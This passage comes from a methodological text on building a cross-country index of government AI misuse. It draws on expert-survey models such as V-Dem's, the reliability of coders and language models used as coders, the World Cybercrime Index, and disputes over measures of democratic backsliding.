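The team can also measure how well its researchers search. It could set aside ten cases known from court files, without telling the researcher which they are, and see how many the ordinary search finds. If the researcher finds seven, the chance of finding a case with a public trace is about 70 per cent, at least for cases that reach court. Two researchers could also search the same country separately and apply the overlap formula to their lists to estimate how many findable cases they both missed. This would not estimate how many cases the government had kept secret.

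### Recording "no evidence found"

A count of zero may mean that a researcher searched thoroughly and found nothing, or that there was nothing to search. The US State Department's latest reports show how easily readers could confuse the two. Its 2024 report on El Salvador states that there were "no credible reports" of human rights abuses, although the 2023 edition had described many (JURIST, *US State Department scales back numerous human rights abuses in 2024 report*, 2025), including "life-threatening prison conditions" (Axios, *State Department releases scaled-back human rights reports*, 2025). The department said it had "streamlined" the reports to make them more useful and to follow its legal mandate and the administration's orders, but Amnesty accused it of putting politics ahead of the truth.

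A coder who took the new sentence literally would record a great improvement in El Salvador, even though the most obvious change was in the report itself. Many other entries also shrank. The one on Israel went from more than 22,000 words to fewer than 1,500, according to the Bush Center's *What to know about the State Department's new human rights reports* (2025). Freedom House notes that the reports no longer have sections on prison conditions or the right to a fair trial. Coders should treat a missing section as missing data, not as evidence that prison conditions or trials are acceptable.

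The department's report for 1982 was badly wrong about Guatemala. It described a "marked decrease" in killings and disappearances in the cities and an improvement in the army's conduct by the end of the year. Truth commissions later found that Guatemala had more state killings and disappearances in 1982 than had ever been reported for any country in the hemisphere. Clark and Sikkink attribute the error partly to the Reagan administration's wish for better relations with the Guatemalan government.

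The choice of source still makes a difference. For 2024, the Political Terror Scale gave its best score to 33 per cent of the State Department's country reports, 21 per cent of Amnesty's and 7 per cent of those by Human Rights Watch, another campaigning organisation. Coverage could explain much of this, since the State Department covers 198 countries and territories and Human Rights Watch only 104, perhaps the more troubled ones. But coverage can't easily explain why Amnesty's reports received the worst score 16 times and the State Department's only 13 times, even though the State Department covers more countries.

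A misuse index should therefore use at least four codes:

| Code | What the coder must have | What it adds to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse documented | A public source that meets the definition | At least one misuse |
| Proper use documented | Evidence that a particular use met the standard | No misuse for that use only |
| Searched, nothing found | A completed search log | A range that starts at zero |
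| Not adequately searched | A record of what was missing | No score |

The width of the range for "searched, nothing found" depends on how likely misuse is to be detected. If each misuse has an independent 50 per cent chance of detection, a country with five misuses would have no reported cases only about 3 per cent of the time, so zero reports would be reasonable evidence that it had no more than four. At 10 per cent detection, zero reports are compatible with up to 28 misuses, and at 2 per cent with up to 148. These figures again require an estimate of the detection rate, but even a rough one is better than treating all zeros alike.

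Fariss's model similarly keeps a country in the data when an indicator is missing, but its estimate becomes less certain. He also singles out one torture dataset whose creators say plainly that it measures reports of torture, not the amount of torture. An index that can't estimate how much misuse is detected should likewise call its score "documented misuse".

The Global Index on Responsible AI could show where missing information makes a score uncertain, without collecting any new cases. Its largest penalty for misuse is 10 per cent, so a country with a raw score of 60, no documented misuse and little public information could get a range of 54 to 60 instead of a score of 60. The index would then rank it above another country only if their ranges didn't overlap. On a map, countries where nobody could search properly for cases should be grey, not the colour of the best performers.

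## Turning expert ratings into country scores

Index makers ask experts when records are missing, mainly because a country where nobody can search properly for cases may still have lawyers, journalists and former officials who know roughly what its police do. Governments that order political killings, for example, rarely publish a count. V-Dem asks experts how far each country's authorities respect freedom from political killings, on a scale from 0 (killings are systematic and top leaders typically approve them) to 4 (there are none). About five experts rate each country independently. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project turns their answers into a score.

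Two experts may draw the line between "occasionally" and "frequently" in different places. An expert on a country's courts may know little about its police software. Where nobody has good evidence, experts may rely on the country's reputation or the same few newspaper stories. Readers usually can't tell whether this has happened, because V-Dem's coders don't record the facts behind their scores, as Maerz and Weidmann point out in *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*.

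Experts also disagree most about the countries where outside information would be most useful. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, measured the spread of V-Dem's expert ratings for 2023. The standard deviation averaged about 0.25 for Switzerland and Denmark but about 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya, a large spread on scales that mostly have four or five steps. Experts generally disagreed more about poorer and less democratic countries.

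### How two coders can differ and still agree

V-Dem's model is mainly a remedy for coders who use the same scale differently. For each coder and each category k, it has the form:

Pr(rating ≤ k) = Φ(τ − βz)

Here z is the country's true level, with higher values for better conduct, τ is the coder's threshold for category k, and β is the coder's reliability. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50 per cent, Φ(1) is 84 per cent and Φ(−1) is 16 per cent. The formula resembles the one Fariss used for torture reports, except that each coder has their own thresholds.

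Suppose a survey asks how often the police use face recognition against peaceful protesters, from 0 ("extremely often") to 4 ("never, or almost never"). Anna and Boris both rate a country whose true level is 0.5, and both have a reliability of 1. Anna is lenient, with thresholds of −2, −1, 0 and 1 for categories 0 to 3. Boris is stricter, with thresholds of −1, 0, 1 and 2.

| Rating | Chance that Anna gives it | Chance that Boris gives it |
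|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 7% |
| 1 | 6% | 24% |
| 2 | 24% | 38% |
| 3 | 38% | 24% |
| 4 | 31% | 7% |

Anna's chance of giving a 3, for example, is Φ(1 − 0.5) − Φ(0 − 0.5), or 69 − 31 = 38 per cent. Her most likely rating is 3 and Boris's is 2, although they have the same opinion of the country. If an index averaged raw ratings, a country with five coders like Anna would score almost a full category higher than an identical country with five coders like Boris. With the right thresholds, both sets of ratings lead to an estimate of 0.5.

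Reliability measures how strongly a coder's ratings respond to the country. If a coder's threshold for category 2 is 0 and their reliability is 1, the chance of a rating of 2 or lower falls from 50 to 2 per cent when the country improves from 0 to 2. With a reliability of 0.2, it falls only to 34 per cent, so the rating is weak evidence about the country and gets less weight in the score.

A model of this kind doesn't always improve on a plain average. Marquardt and Pemstein (2018) simulated expert surveys in *Estimating Latent Traits from Expert Surveys* and found that the two methods did about equally well when experts differed little in reliability and in their use of the scale. The model did better when experts differed a lot. Experts on AI misuse would probably differ a lot, since hardly anyone has a settled idea of what "frequent" misuse looks like.

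### Bridge coders and imaginary countries

An index team can learn that Boris is stricter than Anna only if both rate something in common. Most V-Dem coders rate only one country. If all of a country's coders are lenient, their ratings look just like accurate ratings of a better country.

V-Dem therefore recruits bridge coders, who rate a second country over a long period, and lateral coders, who rate several other countries for a single year, usually 2012. Neither group is large enough, because few people know several countries well. Since 2016 V-Dem has also used anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary countries that any coder can rate. A vignette for a misuse index might read: "The police scanned faces at two of the year's forty large protests, both times without a court order, and questioned some of the people they identified." If Anna gives this a 3 and Boris a 2, the difference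 must come from their thresholds or from chance, because both are rating the same facts. Having them rate several vignettes would help to tell which.

Vignettes also need testing, and V-Dem replaces those that coders rank inconsistently. Close to 80 per cent of returning coders have often answered the vignettes, but some opt out. Pemstein and colleagues concede that they still lack the overlapping ratings needed to make countries fully comparable.

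When a country has few links to others, V-Dem's estimates rely heavily on its coders' average rating, which in effect assumes that these coders use the scale like everyone else. The usual alternative is to start every country at the world average. When Pemstein and colleagues tried this for political killings, the Dutch score fell in 2013 and 2014, even though this was the only period for which every coder agreed that the Netherlands had no such killings. Using the coders' average therefore seems right, but it means that a poorly connected country's score still reflects how lenient or strict its coders are.

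Vignettes also can't make up for what experts don't know. Everyone who reads about the imaginary police force knows exactly what it did, but a real force may have hidden half of its searches.

### When every coder makes the same mistake

Suppose a country's true level is −1, but censorship hides most of the abuse and all five coders perceive it as 0.5. Their ratings will be the same as for a country that really is at 0.5, so analysing the ratings can't reveal the mistake. Pemstein and colleagues write that their model "largely assumes away" systematic biases other than differences in thresholds.

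V-Dem publishes an uncertainty interval with each score, a range that should contain the true value with 68 per cent probability if the model is right. The interval widens when a country has few coders or they disagree. A mistake that all the coders share doesn't widen it, because they still agree.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let each coder's own error have a standard deviation of 1, and let the error that all of them share also have a standard deviation of 1. For a simple average of n coders:

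error suggested by their disagreement = √(1/n)

actual error = √(1 + 1/n)

With 5 coders, the typical error estimated from their disagreement is 0.45, but the actual typical error is 1.10. With 50 coders, the estimate falls to 0.14, but the actual error only falls to 1.01. Recruiting 45 more experts would therefore shrink the interval to about a third of its width but reduce the actual error by less than a tenth.

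Detection bias is the mistake that experts rating misuse are most likely to share. In the imaginary country Y, the press reported 4 of 40 misuses, and experts who rely on the press would know about the same 4. Expert ratings improve on a count of reported cases only if the experts know things the press didn't report, as a defence lawyer who has read police files might. A misuse survey should ask experts where they got their information. Five ratings based on the same newspaper article should count for little more than one.

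### Who makes a reliable expert

In *What makes experts reliable?*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2019) studied V-Dem's pool of more than 3,000 experts. They chose six of 121 questions at random, including ones on the harassment of journalists and the autonomy of opposition parties, and estimated the reliability of the experts who had answered each one. They then tested which characteristics of the experts were associated with reliability, adjusting for how hard some countries and years are to rate.

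Most characteristics of the experts made little difference to their reliability. Women were about as reliable as men, which is reassuring because most of the experts were men, and the model could have rated women as less reliable for noticing things that men missed. Age and living in the country also made little difference. Experts who varied their ratings more were more reliable on all six questions, and confident experts were more reliable on five. Experts who had failed an easy test, by calling Sweden undemocratic or North Korea democratic, were less reliable on four.

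These results are useful for recruiting, but "reliable" here means only that an expert's ratings follow those of other experts on the same cases. Suppose one coder learns from a friend in the police about two years of secret face scanning that the other coders don't know about. If she marks the country down for only those two years, her ratings differ from theirs, so the model treats her as less reliable and gives her ratings less weight. If she is always harsher than they are, the model treats her as a strict rater and adjusts her scores upward, which also discounts what she knows.

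Some political scientists suspect that experts also share a bias, rating their own countries lower because they are pessimistic about democracy worldwide. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* with 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those eligible. Roughly half answered a question about global democracy first, and the rest started with questions about their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), the first group rated their country's democratic trend at 0.31 and the second at 0.35, a difference that was not statistically significant.

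The survey also asked about restaurants as a comparison. Experts who had first thought about global democracy rated their country's restaurants at 0.63, against 0.71 for the others, a statistically significant difference. Marquardt and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that experts can keep pessimism about the world out of judgements in their own field. This sign is weaker than it looks, because the 95 per cent interval for the effect on democracy ratings ran from −0.11 to 0.02, which includes an effect as large as the one on restaurants. Thinking about global democracy may also have changed few experts' moods, because 88 per cent of the experts already thought that it had declined.

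Their analysis of real V-Dem ratings is more persuasive. They estimated that replacing the experts with an equally optimistic group would move the typical change in a country's ratings from −0.03 to 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1. The experts' mood therefore seems to be a small problem, though none of this tests whether they all lack the same facts.

### Agreement when misuse is rare

Coders who classify news reports or court files can also appear to agree far more than they do. Suppose two coders each read 100 reports and decide which document AI misuse.

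| | Second coder: misuse | Second coder: no misuse |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: misuse | 1 | 4 |
| First coder: no misuse | 4 | 91 |

The two coders agree on 92 of the 100 reports, but that figure overstates how well they agree on what counts as misuse. Of the nine reports that at least one coder marked as misuse, they agree on only one. Replacing all of the second coder's ratings with "no misuse" would raise overall agreement to 95 per cent.

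Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. Each coder marks 5 per cent of the reports, so:

agreement by chance = (0.05 × 0.05) + (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.905

κ = (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 0.16 is poor.

Kappa can mislead as well, because it depends on how common misuse is. Suppose two coders each recognise 90 per cent of the reports that describe misuse and wrongly mark 5 per cent of other reports as misuse, with independent errors. If half of the reports describe misuse, the coders agree 86 per cent of the time and kappa is 0.72. If only 2 per cent do, agreement rises to 90 per cent but kappa falls to 0.23, even though the coders' error rates are the same.

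The low kappa is still a useful warning, because when misuse is that rare, each coder marks about 1.8 real cases and 4.9 false ones per 100 reports, so nearly three-quarters of the marks are wrong. An index team should publish all four cells of the table and have someone else check every report that either coder marks. It could also test coders on a batch with plenty of known cases, but it shouldn't present that batch's kappa as the kappa for ordinary work.

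### Language models as coders

Experts are slow and hard to recruit, so researchers have tried language models instead. Weidmann and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 rate 171 countries on 54 V-Dem questions, giving them only the country's name, the year and the question. On average, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with V-Dem's scores at 0.64 and Llama-3.1's at 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match.

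GPT-4o rated about 80 per cent of countries lower than the experts did, while Llama rated 97 per cent of countries higher. Averaging the two models' ratings reduced the typical difference from the experts' ratings to about 0.1 of a step, but nobody could have known in advance that the errors would cancel. Each model matched the experts closely on countries where the experts agreed with each other, and did worst where they disagreed, which is where another opinion was most needed.

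Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the test in *JEV versus LLMs* with newer models and 53 of the questions. The correlation was 0.63 for GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, 0.59 for Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, and 0.68 for JEV, a commercial model that picks from a list of answers instead of writing text. None of these is among the strongest models available, so the results don't show how well a leading one would do. The correlations may also overstate the newer models' ability, because V-Dem published its scores before the models were trained, and the models may have partly memorized them. All the models did worse on scores that had changed since the previous year, which is a serious weakness in an index meant to detect when a government starts misusing AI.

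Models do much better when they are given relevant documents. In the same study, JEV's estimates of British parties' economic positions, based on their manifestos, correlated at 0.97 with experts' placements, and GPT-6 Luna's at 0.98. A misuse index should therefore give a model documents such as court judgments and procurement contracts, rather than ask it to rate a country without them. Maerz and Weidmann propose something similar for V-Dem, with models compiling background information with references and human coders verifying it.

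Models tend to make the same mistakes, so polling many models is different from polling many experts. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the majority vote did not always select it.

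Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among those from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even JEV and ordinary language models repeated each other's errors when marking work. For country ratings, a likely cause is overlapping training text. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), which uses a panel of models to estimate the positions of political actors in the Middle East, warns that the models may all share the outlook of English-language media. If fifteen models agree about Turkmenistan, their ratings may rest on little more than the same few English articles.

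### The World Cybercrime Index

In *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index*, Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues (2024) used an expert survey to rank countries by cybercrime, which offenders hide. They explain that technical records are a poor guide to where criminals live. A man in Romania can use hijacked computers in the United States to send spam that links to fake websites in China. A study that relied on internet addresses, *Exploring the global geography of cybercrime and its driving forces*, found that most of the addresses involved in cybercrime were in high-income regions, which may largely reflect where the computers are. Prosecutions are also an imperfect guide because they partly reflect how hard the police work.

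Bruce and colleagues contacted 245 people who investigate cybercrime, and 92 completed the survey between March and October 2021. Participants needed at least five years' experience of tracking offenders, which excluded most academics and writers. The researchers recruited most participants through personal contacts and referrals. Of those who gave a nationality, 39 came from Europe and 27 from North America, but only 8 from Africa and 3 from South America.

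The survey covered five types of profit-driven crime: technical products and services, attacks and extortion, data theft, scams, and money laundering. For each type, participants named up to five countries that they considered the most significant sources. They then rated every country they had named from 1 to 10 on the impact of its crime, and on the professionalism and technical skill of its offenders. Bruce and colleagues combined the answers like this:

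score for one type = average rating × (nominations ÷ 92) × 10

The average covers all three ratings. If half of the participants named a country and rated it 8, it would score 40 out of 100. In the published table, the overall score equals the average of the five type scores.

| Country | Impact | Professionalism | Technical skill | Scams score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 8.96 | 8.81 | 8.73 | 21.70 | 58.39 |
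| United States | 7.99 | 7.21 | 7.21 | 22.72 | 25.01 |
| Nigeria | 8.25 | 6.49 | 5.80 | 52.17 | 21.28 |
| Belarus | 6.84 | 7.20 | 7.32 | None | 3.87 |
| Ghana | 8.57 | 6.83 | 6.09 | 10.36 | 3.58 |

The experts seem to have distinguished harm from technical skill fairly well, which matters because two of the three ratings concern skill. They put Nigeria far ahead of every other country for scams but gave its offenders some of the lowest skill ratings in the top 15. Ghana has the second-highest impact rating in that group, although its skill rating is also low. Recalculating the scores from impact alone makes only one change to the order of the 15, moving Ghana ahead of Belarus.

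The ranking depends mostly on nominations, so the ratings matter little. Russia's average rating is only about a quarter higher than Ghana's, but its overall score is 16 times as high. The published figures imply that Russia received 304 of 460 possible nominations and Ghana 23. It is unclear whether experts named a country as a "significant" source because it had many offenders, a few very skilled ones, or just a reputation for cybercrime. The score also isn't adjusted for population or internet use, so it can't show whether people in the United States are more inclined to cybercrime than people in Ghana.

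The limit of five nominations favours famous countries even more. If all 92 participants had considered a country the sixth most important source of every type of crime, it would have scored zero. Of the 197 countries, 100 received no nomination, and Bruce and colleagues infer that close to 100 countries are of little concern. That inference is too strong, especially for parts of Africa and South America, where the survey had few experts who might have known of crime that others missed.

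Bruce and colleagues checked whether experts were biased when rating their own countries. Participants rated countries where they lived or held citizenship as slightly more serious sources of crime than other participants did, though not consistently. They may have known more about crime at home. The researchers also note that their top countries match those in detailed case studies. This is some reassurance, but scholars may choose which countries to study based on the same reputations that guided the experts.

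A survey on AI misuse could keep the separate ratings for impact and skill and leave skill out of the score. It could also give each expert a list of countries in regions they know, with "don't know" as an option, instead of letting experts name whichever countries came to mind. An expert who had heard nothing about Turkmenistan could then say so, and Turkmenistan would get a missing value rather than a zero.

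## What the disputes over democracy indices show

Political scientists have argued for decades about how far to trust democracy ratings. Their arguments also apply to a misuse index because democracy, like misuse, is a contested idea about how governments behave, and governments that violate democratic principles often hide what they do.

### Concept, measurement and aggregation

*Conceptualizing and Measuring Democracy* (Munck and Verkuilen, 2002) divided building an index into three tasks: defining the concept, measuring its parts, and aggregating the measurements into a score. It concluded that no existing index did all three well. *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, a 2024 article by Knutsen, Marquardt and other leading members of the V-Dem project, summarises some of its verdicts. Munck and Verkuilen judged that Freedom House had no clearly specified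 concept of democracy, used several overlapping indicators, and combined them by a simple rule that it did not justify. They were less critical of a yes-or-no measure of whether a country has contested elections, which matches its own definition of democracy, although that definition leaves out much of what people mean by the word.

A misuse index could fail at any of these tasks. Its makers might count buying face-recognition software as misuse, when it only makes misuse possible. They might use separate indicators for surveillance of protesters and abuse of face recognition, so that a single police operation counts twice. Or they might average all the indicators, so that a country whose government uses AI to hunt dissidents gets a better score for having few voice-cloning gangs. Munck and Verkuilen wanted the formula to follow from the concept. For example, if a country can't be democratic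 without free elections, the index should multiply by the election score instead of averaging it with the others.

### Raters with consistent leanings

Even with a good concept, raters may favour some countries. Bollen and Paxton (2000), in *Subjective Measures of Liberal Democracy*, studied eight indicators from three raters between 1972 and 1988. Raymond Gastil and Leonard Sussman rated countries for Freedom House, and Arthur Banks ran a separate data archive. Leaving out the weights, their model was:

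rating = country's democracy + rater's leaning + random error

A rater's leaning is a systematic error that tends to push his ratings of a country up or down together. In every year, the model fitted better when it included leanings. Leanings accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the variation in Banks's ratings of how competitively candidates are nominated, and about 10 per cent in several other indicators. Gastil's political-rights scale did much better, with democracy itself accounting for 94 per cent of its variation.

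Gastil tended to mark down Marxist-Leninist countries and mark up Christian countries and monarchies. Banks tended to mark up Marxist-Leninist countries from 1980 on. In 1980, Gastil's bias was 0.88 standard deviations lower for Marxist-Leninist countries than for others, or roughly one point out of ten on his civil-liberties scale.

Bollen and Paxton also tested whether the raters' leanings came from knowing less about some countries. News coverage, land area and the number of radios and televisions explained little. Ideology, religion and form of government explained more, and Bollen and Paxton interpret this as raters being more lenient towards countries that feel close to their own. An expert on AI misuse might likewise judge the British police more leniently than the Chinese police for the same search. An index team could check for this by giving experts identical descriptions of a police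 operation with different country names.

The model can't show which rater was right about the communist countries, and if all three leaned the same way, its estimates of democracy would include that leaning. Bollen and Paxton acknowledge that they had no "gold standard" to compare the ratings with.

Tests of whether Freedom House favours American allies have the same weakness. *Testing for a Political Bias in Freedom House Democracy Scores* compares Freedom House's ratings with those of several other indices to see whether a country's ties to the United States explain the differences. The study finds consistent evidence of a substantial bias up to 1988, and less consistent evidence of a smaller one since. Faults in the other indices could explain part of this result, but a systematic link with American ties is hard to attribute to random error. If a government or an AI company pays for a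 misuse index, critics will probably run the same test on it.

### Little and Meng's counts

By the early 2020s the main expert ratings showed democracy in decline. V-Dem reported in 2023 that the average person in the world had no more democracy than in 1986. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Little and Meng asked whether the decline also appeared in "objective" indicators, meaning ones on which qualified people with the same information would agree. Their main example was whether the ruling party loses elections. Leaders who ban opponents or take over the media usually do it to stay in power, so if more of them were succeeding, ruling parties should be losing elections less often.

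| What they counted | Trend |
|---|---|
| Ruling party loses the election | Roughly flat since about 2000 |
| Winners' share of votes or seats | Fell somewhat |
| Multiparty elections, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
| Attempts to evade term limits, 2000–2018 | 60 attempts in 234 cases, 34 of them successful, with no clear trend |
| Journalists jailed for their work | Rising since about 2000 |
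| Journalists murdered for their work | Falling since about 2008 |

Little and Meng also averaged 12 indicators, excluding those on journalists, into one objective index. In 2020 this index was almost at its highest level ever, while the V-Dem and Freedom House averages had declined modestly. If larger countries are given more weight, the objective index falls from about 2018, but the fall depends heavily on India and China.

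They offer two explanations for the gap. One is that the experts became harsher:

change in average score = real change + change in the experts' shared error

If the average rating falls by 0.3 and the shared error accounts for 0.2 of that, democracy has declined by only 0.1. V-Dem's rating model allows for strict and lenient coders but assumes that each coder's strictness stays the same over time. Meanwhile, news about democratic decline increased, and in one dataset the number of reported events per affected country more than doubled between 2000 and 2018. Coders therefore had more bad news to read, though that doesn't prove it changed their ratings. Knutsen and colleagues reply that real events may have driven both the news and the ratings.

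The other explanation is that leaders switched to subtler methods that experts notice but counts don't record. Little and Meng doubt this, because leaders who had become better at subtle abuse should be winning more elections. That is a good argument, but it assumes they would otherwise have been as popular as earlier leaders. An unpopular government that controls the television news might win only as often as a popular one that doesn't. Little and Meng mention this possibility but say they know of no evidence for it.

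### How V-Dem's researchers replied

Knutsen and colleagues first defended the experts. If a worldwide bad mood were lowering the ratings, most countries should decline together. But between 2012 and 2022, only 32 countries had a statistically clear decline on V-Dem's electoral index, 11 improved, and more than 100 did neither. Yearly changes have not become more alike across countries either. Experts who had turned pessimistic might also be expected to lower their old ratings, which they can revise. But fewer than 1.4 per cent changed scores on any of 23 questions from 2019 on, and those who did showed no systematic tendency to go lower.

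These tests are evidence against a pessimism among experts that affects every country equally. They are weaker evidence against a pessimism that affects mainly countries in the news, because that would also leave most scores unchanged. The revision test is weak too, since an expert can be too pessimistic about this year without changing their score for 2009.

Their criticism of the counts is more damaging. They propose a deliberately silly measure that classifies a country as democratic if its name includes the word "democratic". The measure is very reliable because any two coders would agree on the answer. But it has almost no validity, since North Korea, officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, would count as a democracy.

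Little and Meng's own index has a milder version of this problem. It gives China a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen massacre, when V-Dem's score was 0.10. Only four of the 12 indicators had data for China, and all four were easy to score well on. China's score fell to 0.75 in 2018 because Xi Jinping removed term limits from the constitution. Turkey got its highest score, 0.95, in 1980, the year its army seized power.

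Many of the counts also make it easy to get the maximum score. On one scale for legislative elections, a country gets full marks if the largest party wins less than 75 per cent of the seats. A government could jail editors and pack the courts without losing points on that scale, as long as its party stayed below that share. At least a quarter of the indicators were also missing in 43 per cent of country-years, and by V-Dem's scores these gaps were more common where democracy was declining.

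"Objective" data also involve judgement. In one of the election datasets that Little and Meng used, two coders working on the same cases agreed 83 per cent of the time on average, and only 58 per cent on the worst indicator. And a rule can mean different things under different leaders. Rafael Correa abolished term limits in Ecuador so that he could run again, while Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey as he concentrated power in his own office.

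Little and Meng, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, answer that their index was only meant to summarise world trends, so nobody should use it to score a single country. That defence works for some errors, because a score that is too high by the same amount every year doesn't change the trend. But the trend will miss declines in countries that are stuck at the top of the scale or that drop out of the data when they get worse.

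### The argument up to 2026

Not all the critics sided with V-Dem. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* points to Ukraine, which had fairly free elections, varied media and no arrests of opposition leaders while its V-Dem score was falling. The coders may have been reacting to the separatist regions or to the closure of Russian television, but the paper concludes that "we can only guess". Gorokhovskaia (2024) replied for Freedom House in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*. Freedom House's ratings give civil liberties a central place alongside elections.

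*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, used observable facts to predict the scores of three well-known indices. The predicted scores declined, but later and less than some of the originals, and Freedom House's ratings matched recent observable trends particularly badly. These results give some support to Little and Meng, and two of the paper's four authors, Gerring and Pemstein, had signed the V-Dem reply. However, a model trained on expert scores may reproduce errors that the experts share.

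Little and Meng maintain that none of their critics disputes the flat trend in electoral competition. They accept that counts may favour formal institutions, which are easier to observe, and that data on civil liberties might have shown more decline. They also calculate how little a world average reveals about individual countries. If ten countries out of 200 each lose a fifth of the scale:

change in world average = 0.2 × (10 ÷ 200) = 0.01

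They use this to show that miscoding ten countries would barely affect the average. Ten real collapses would barely affect it either, so a publisher of misuse scores shouldn't take a stable world average as reassurance.

The 2025 survey experiment by Marquardt and colleagues tested the mood theory more directly. Thinking about world democracy had no clear effect on experts' views of their own countries. The researchers also compared the experts' opinions with their coding from 2012 to 2023. On questions about liberal democracy, moving from the most negative to the most positive view of the expert's own country was associated with a rise of 0.16 in the coded trend, on a scale from −1 to 1. For views of the world, the rise was 0.09. Experts seem to rely more on their beliefs about the country than on their views of the world, but their beliefs about the country may still come from the news.

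*Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (Crasnow 2025) treats the dispute as a philosophical one about which of three aspects of objectivity a measure should have. The ratings, meanwhile, have continued to fall. V-Dem's experts, who number more than 4,200 according to its *Democracy Report 2026* (V-Dem Institute 2026), found nearly a quarter of countries in democratic decline in 2025. The University of Gothenburg reported in *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies* that six of the ten new cases were in Europe and North America, and called the speed of the American decline unprecedented. Little and Meng's preferred measure, a count of incumbent election losses, is of little use for checking that claim. The party in the White House has lost the last three presidential elections, which looks like healthy competition whatever the winner does in office.

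Both sides may be largely right, because they mostly measured different things. V-Dem's election indicators were among the least likely to decline, which fits Little and Meng's counts. The ratings that fell most often were on freedom of expression, censorship and the repression of civil society, which Little and Meng's index hardly covers. One of their few counts on these subjects, the number of jailed journalists, also got worse.

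### Counts or ratings of AI misuse

A misuse index faces the same choice with worse data. Governments publish election results but not the results of secret face-recognition searches. A team that insists on countable indicators will therefore tend to count what governments and companies publish, such as contracts, camera numbers and AI laws, which measure adoption and policy. Suppose a new law requires a judge's permission for every face search at a protest, and judges approve every request. An index that counts laws would record an improvement, although the police could search for the same people as before.

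An expert who knows those judges could tell that the law doesn't reflect practice, and could distinguish a search for a kidnapped child from a search for the president's critics. But after a year of headlines about AI surveillance, the same expert might give a 2 to conduct that used to get a 3. The academic consortium Democratic Erosion (2025) describes this trade-off in *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion*: subjective measures carry more risk of bias, while objective ones may miss what is hard to measure.

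As a partial remedy, Little and Meng suggest asking experts for facts instead of judgments, such as what percentage of the media the state owns rather than how free the media are. For AI, a survey could ask how many face search requests judges refused last year and whether the police searched for anyone who was not a criminal suspect, though many experts would have to answer "don't know".

The team should also have the same experts rate the same description of an imaginary police force every year. Because the description doesn't change, a drop in its average rating from 3 to 2.6 would mean the experts have become stricter, and the team could adjust the real scores. This would not detect how better reporting affects the ratings of real forces, so the team also needs to record how much information the experts had each year.

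Counts and ratings should appear separately as well as in any combined score, because averaging them would hide any disagreement. Showing them separately lets readers see when they diverge, as they would for the government with the obliging judges, and ask why.

### Why agreement between indices proves little

Publishers often defend an index by showing that it correlates highly with others. This is weak evidence if the indices share an error. Imagine two misuse indices that both rely on the English-language press, so that both also measure how much foreign reporters write about a country:

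Index A = misuse + press attention + A's own error

Index B = misuse + press attention + B's own error

Suppose misuse and press attention are unrelated and each have a variance of 1, and each index's own error has a variance of 0.25.

correlation between A and B = 2 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 0.89

correlation of either with misuse = 1 ÷ √2.25 ≈ 0.67

Misuse explains only 44 per cent of the variation in each index, and press attention explains just as much, so the correlation of 0.89 between the indices is weaker confirmation than it looks.

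Shared errors of this kind occur in practice. The figures that Bollen and Paxton report for 1979 to 1981 imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the leanings of Gastil and Sussman, who both worked at Freedom House and could discuss their ratings. They therefore agreed partly because they made the same errors. Banks's leanings had no substantial correlation with either man's, so his agreement with them is better evidence that the ratings are accurate. But indices published by different people can still share data. For instance, one well-known yes-or-no measure of democracy drew on Banks's data.

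A high correlation can also come mostly from easy cases. Almost any index will put Norway above North Korea, and enough pairs like that will make two indices look similar even if they disagree about the countries in between. When Knutsen and colleagues compared Little and Meng's index with V-Dem's, the correlation was 0.56 among countries that V-Dem scored below 0.4, and only 0.16 among the rest. Easy cases also raise correlations over time. Every major index shows a large rise in democracy after the Cold War, but that agreement doesn't help establish which index is right about the past ten years.

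Indices that correlate strongly can still lead to different conclusions. Collier and Adcock discuss research on whether democracies start fewer wars. In that research, a graded measure of democracy revealed effects that a yes-or-no measure would have missed, although the two kinds of measure are strongly correlated. Similarly, two misuse indices could give most countries similar scores but support different conclusions about whether a new surveillance law reduced abuse.

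Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when they miss different cases. If scores based on newspapers matched scores based on audits of police search logs, press attention would be an unlikely explanation for the match, because auditors can find improper searches that no reporter has heard of.

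## Measuring misuse through victims, platforms and purchases

Few police forces will let auditors read their search logs, so an index team needs other evidence that doesn't come from the press. Victims often know what happened to them, AI companies can see some of what their customers do, and governments sometimes publish what they buy. Each of these sources can provide a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that nobody can observe directly.

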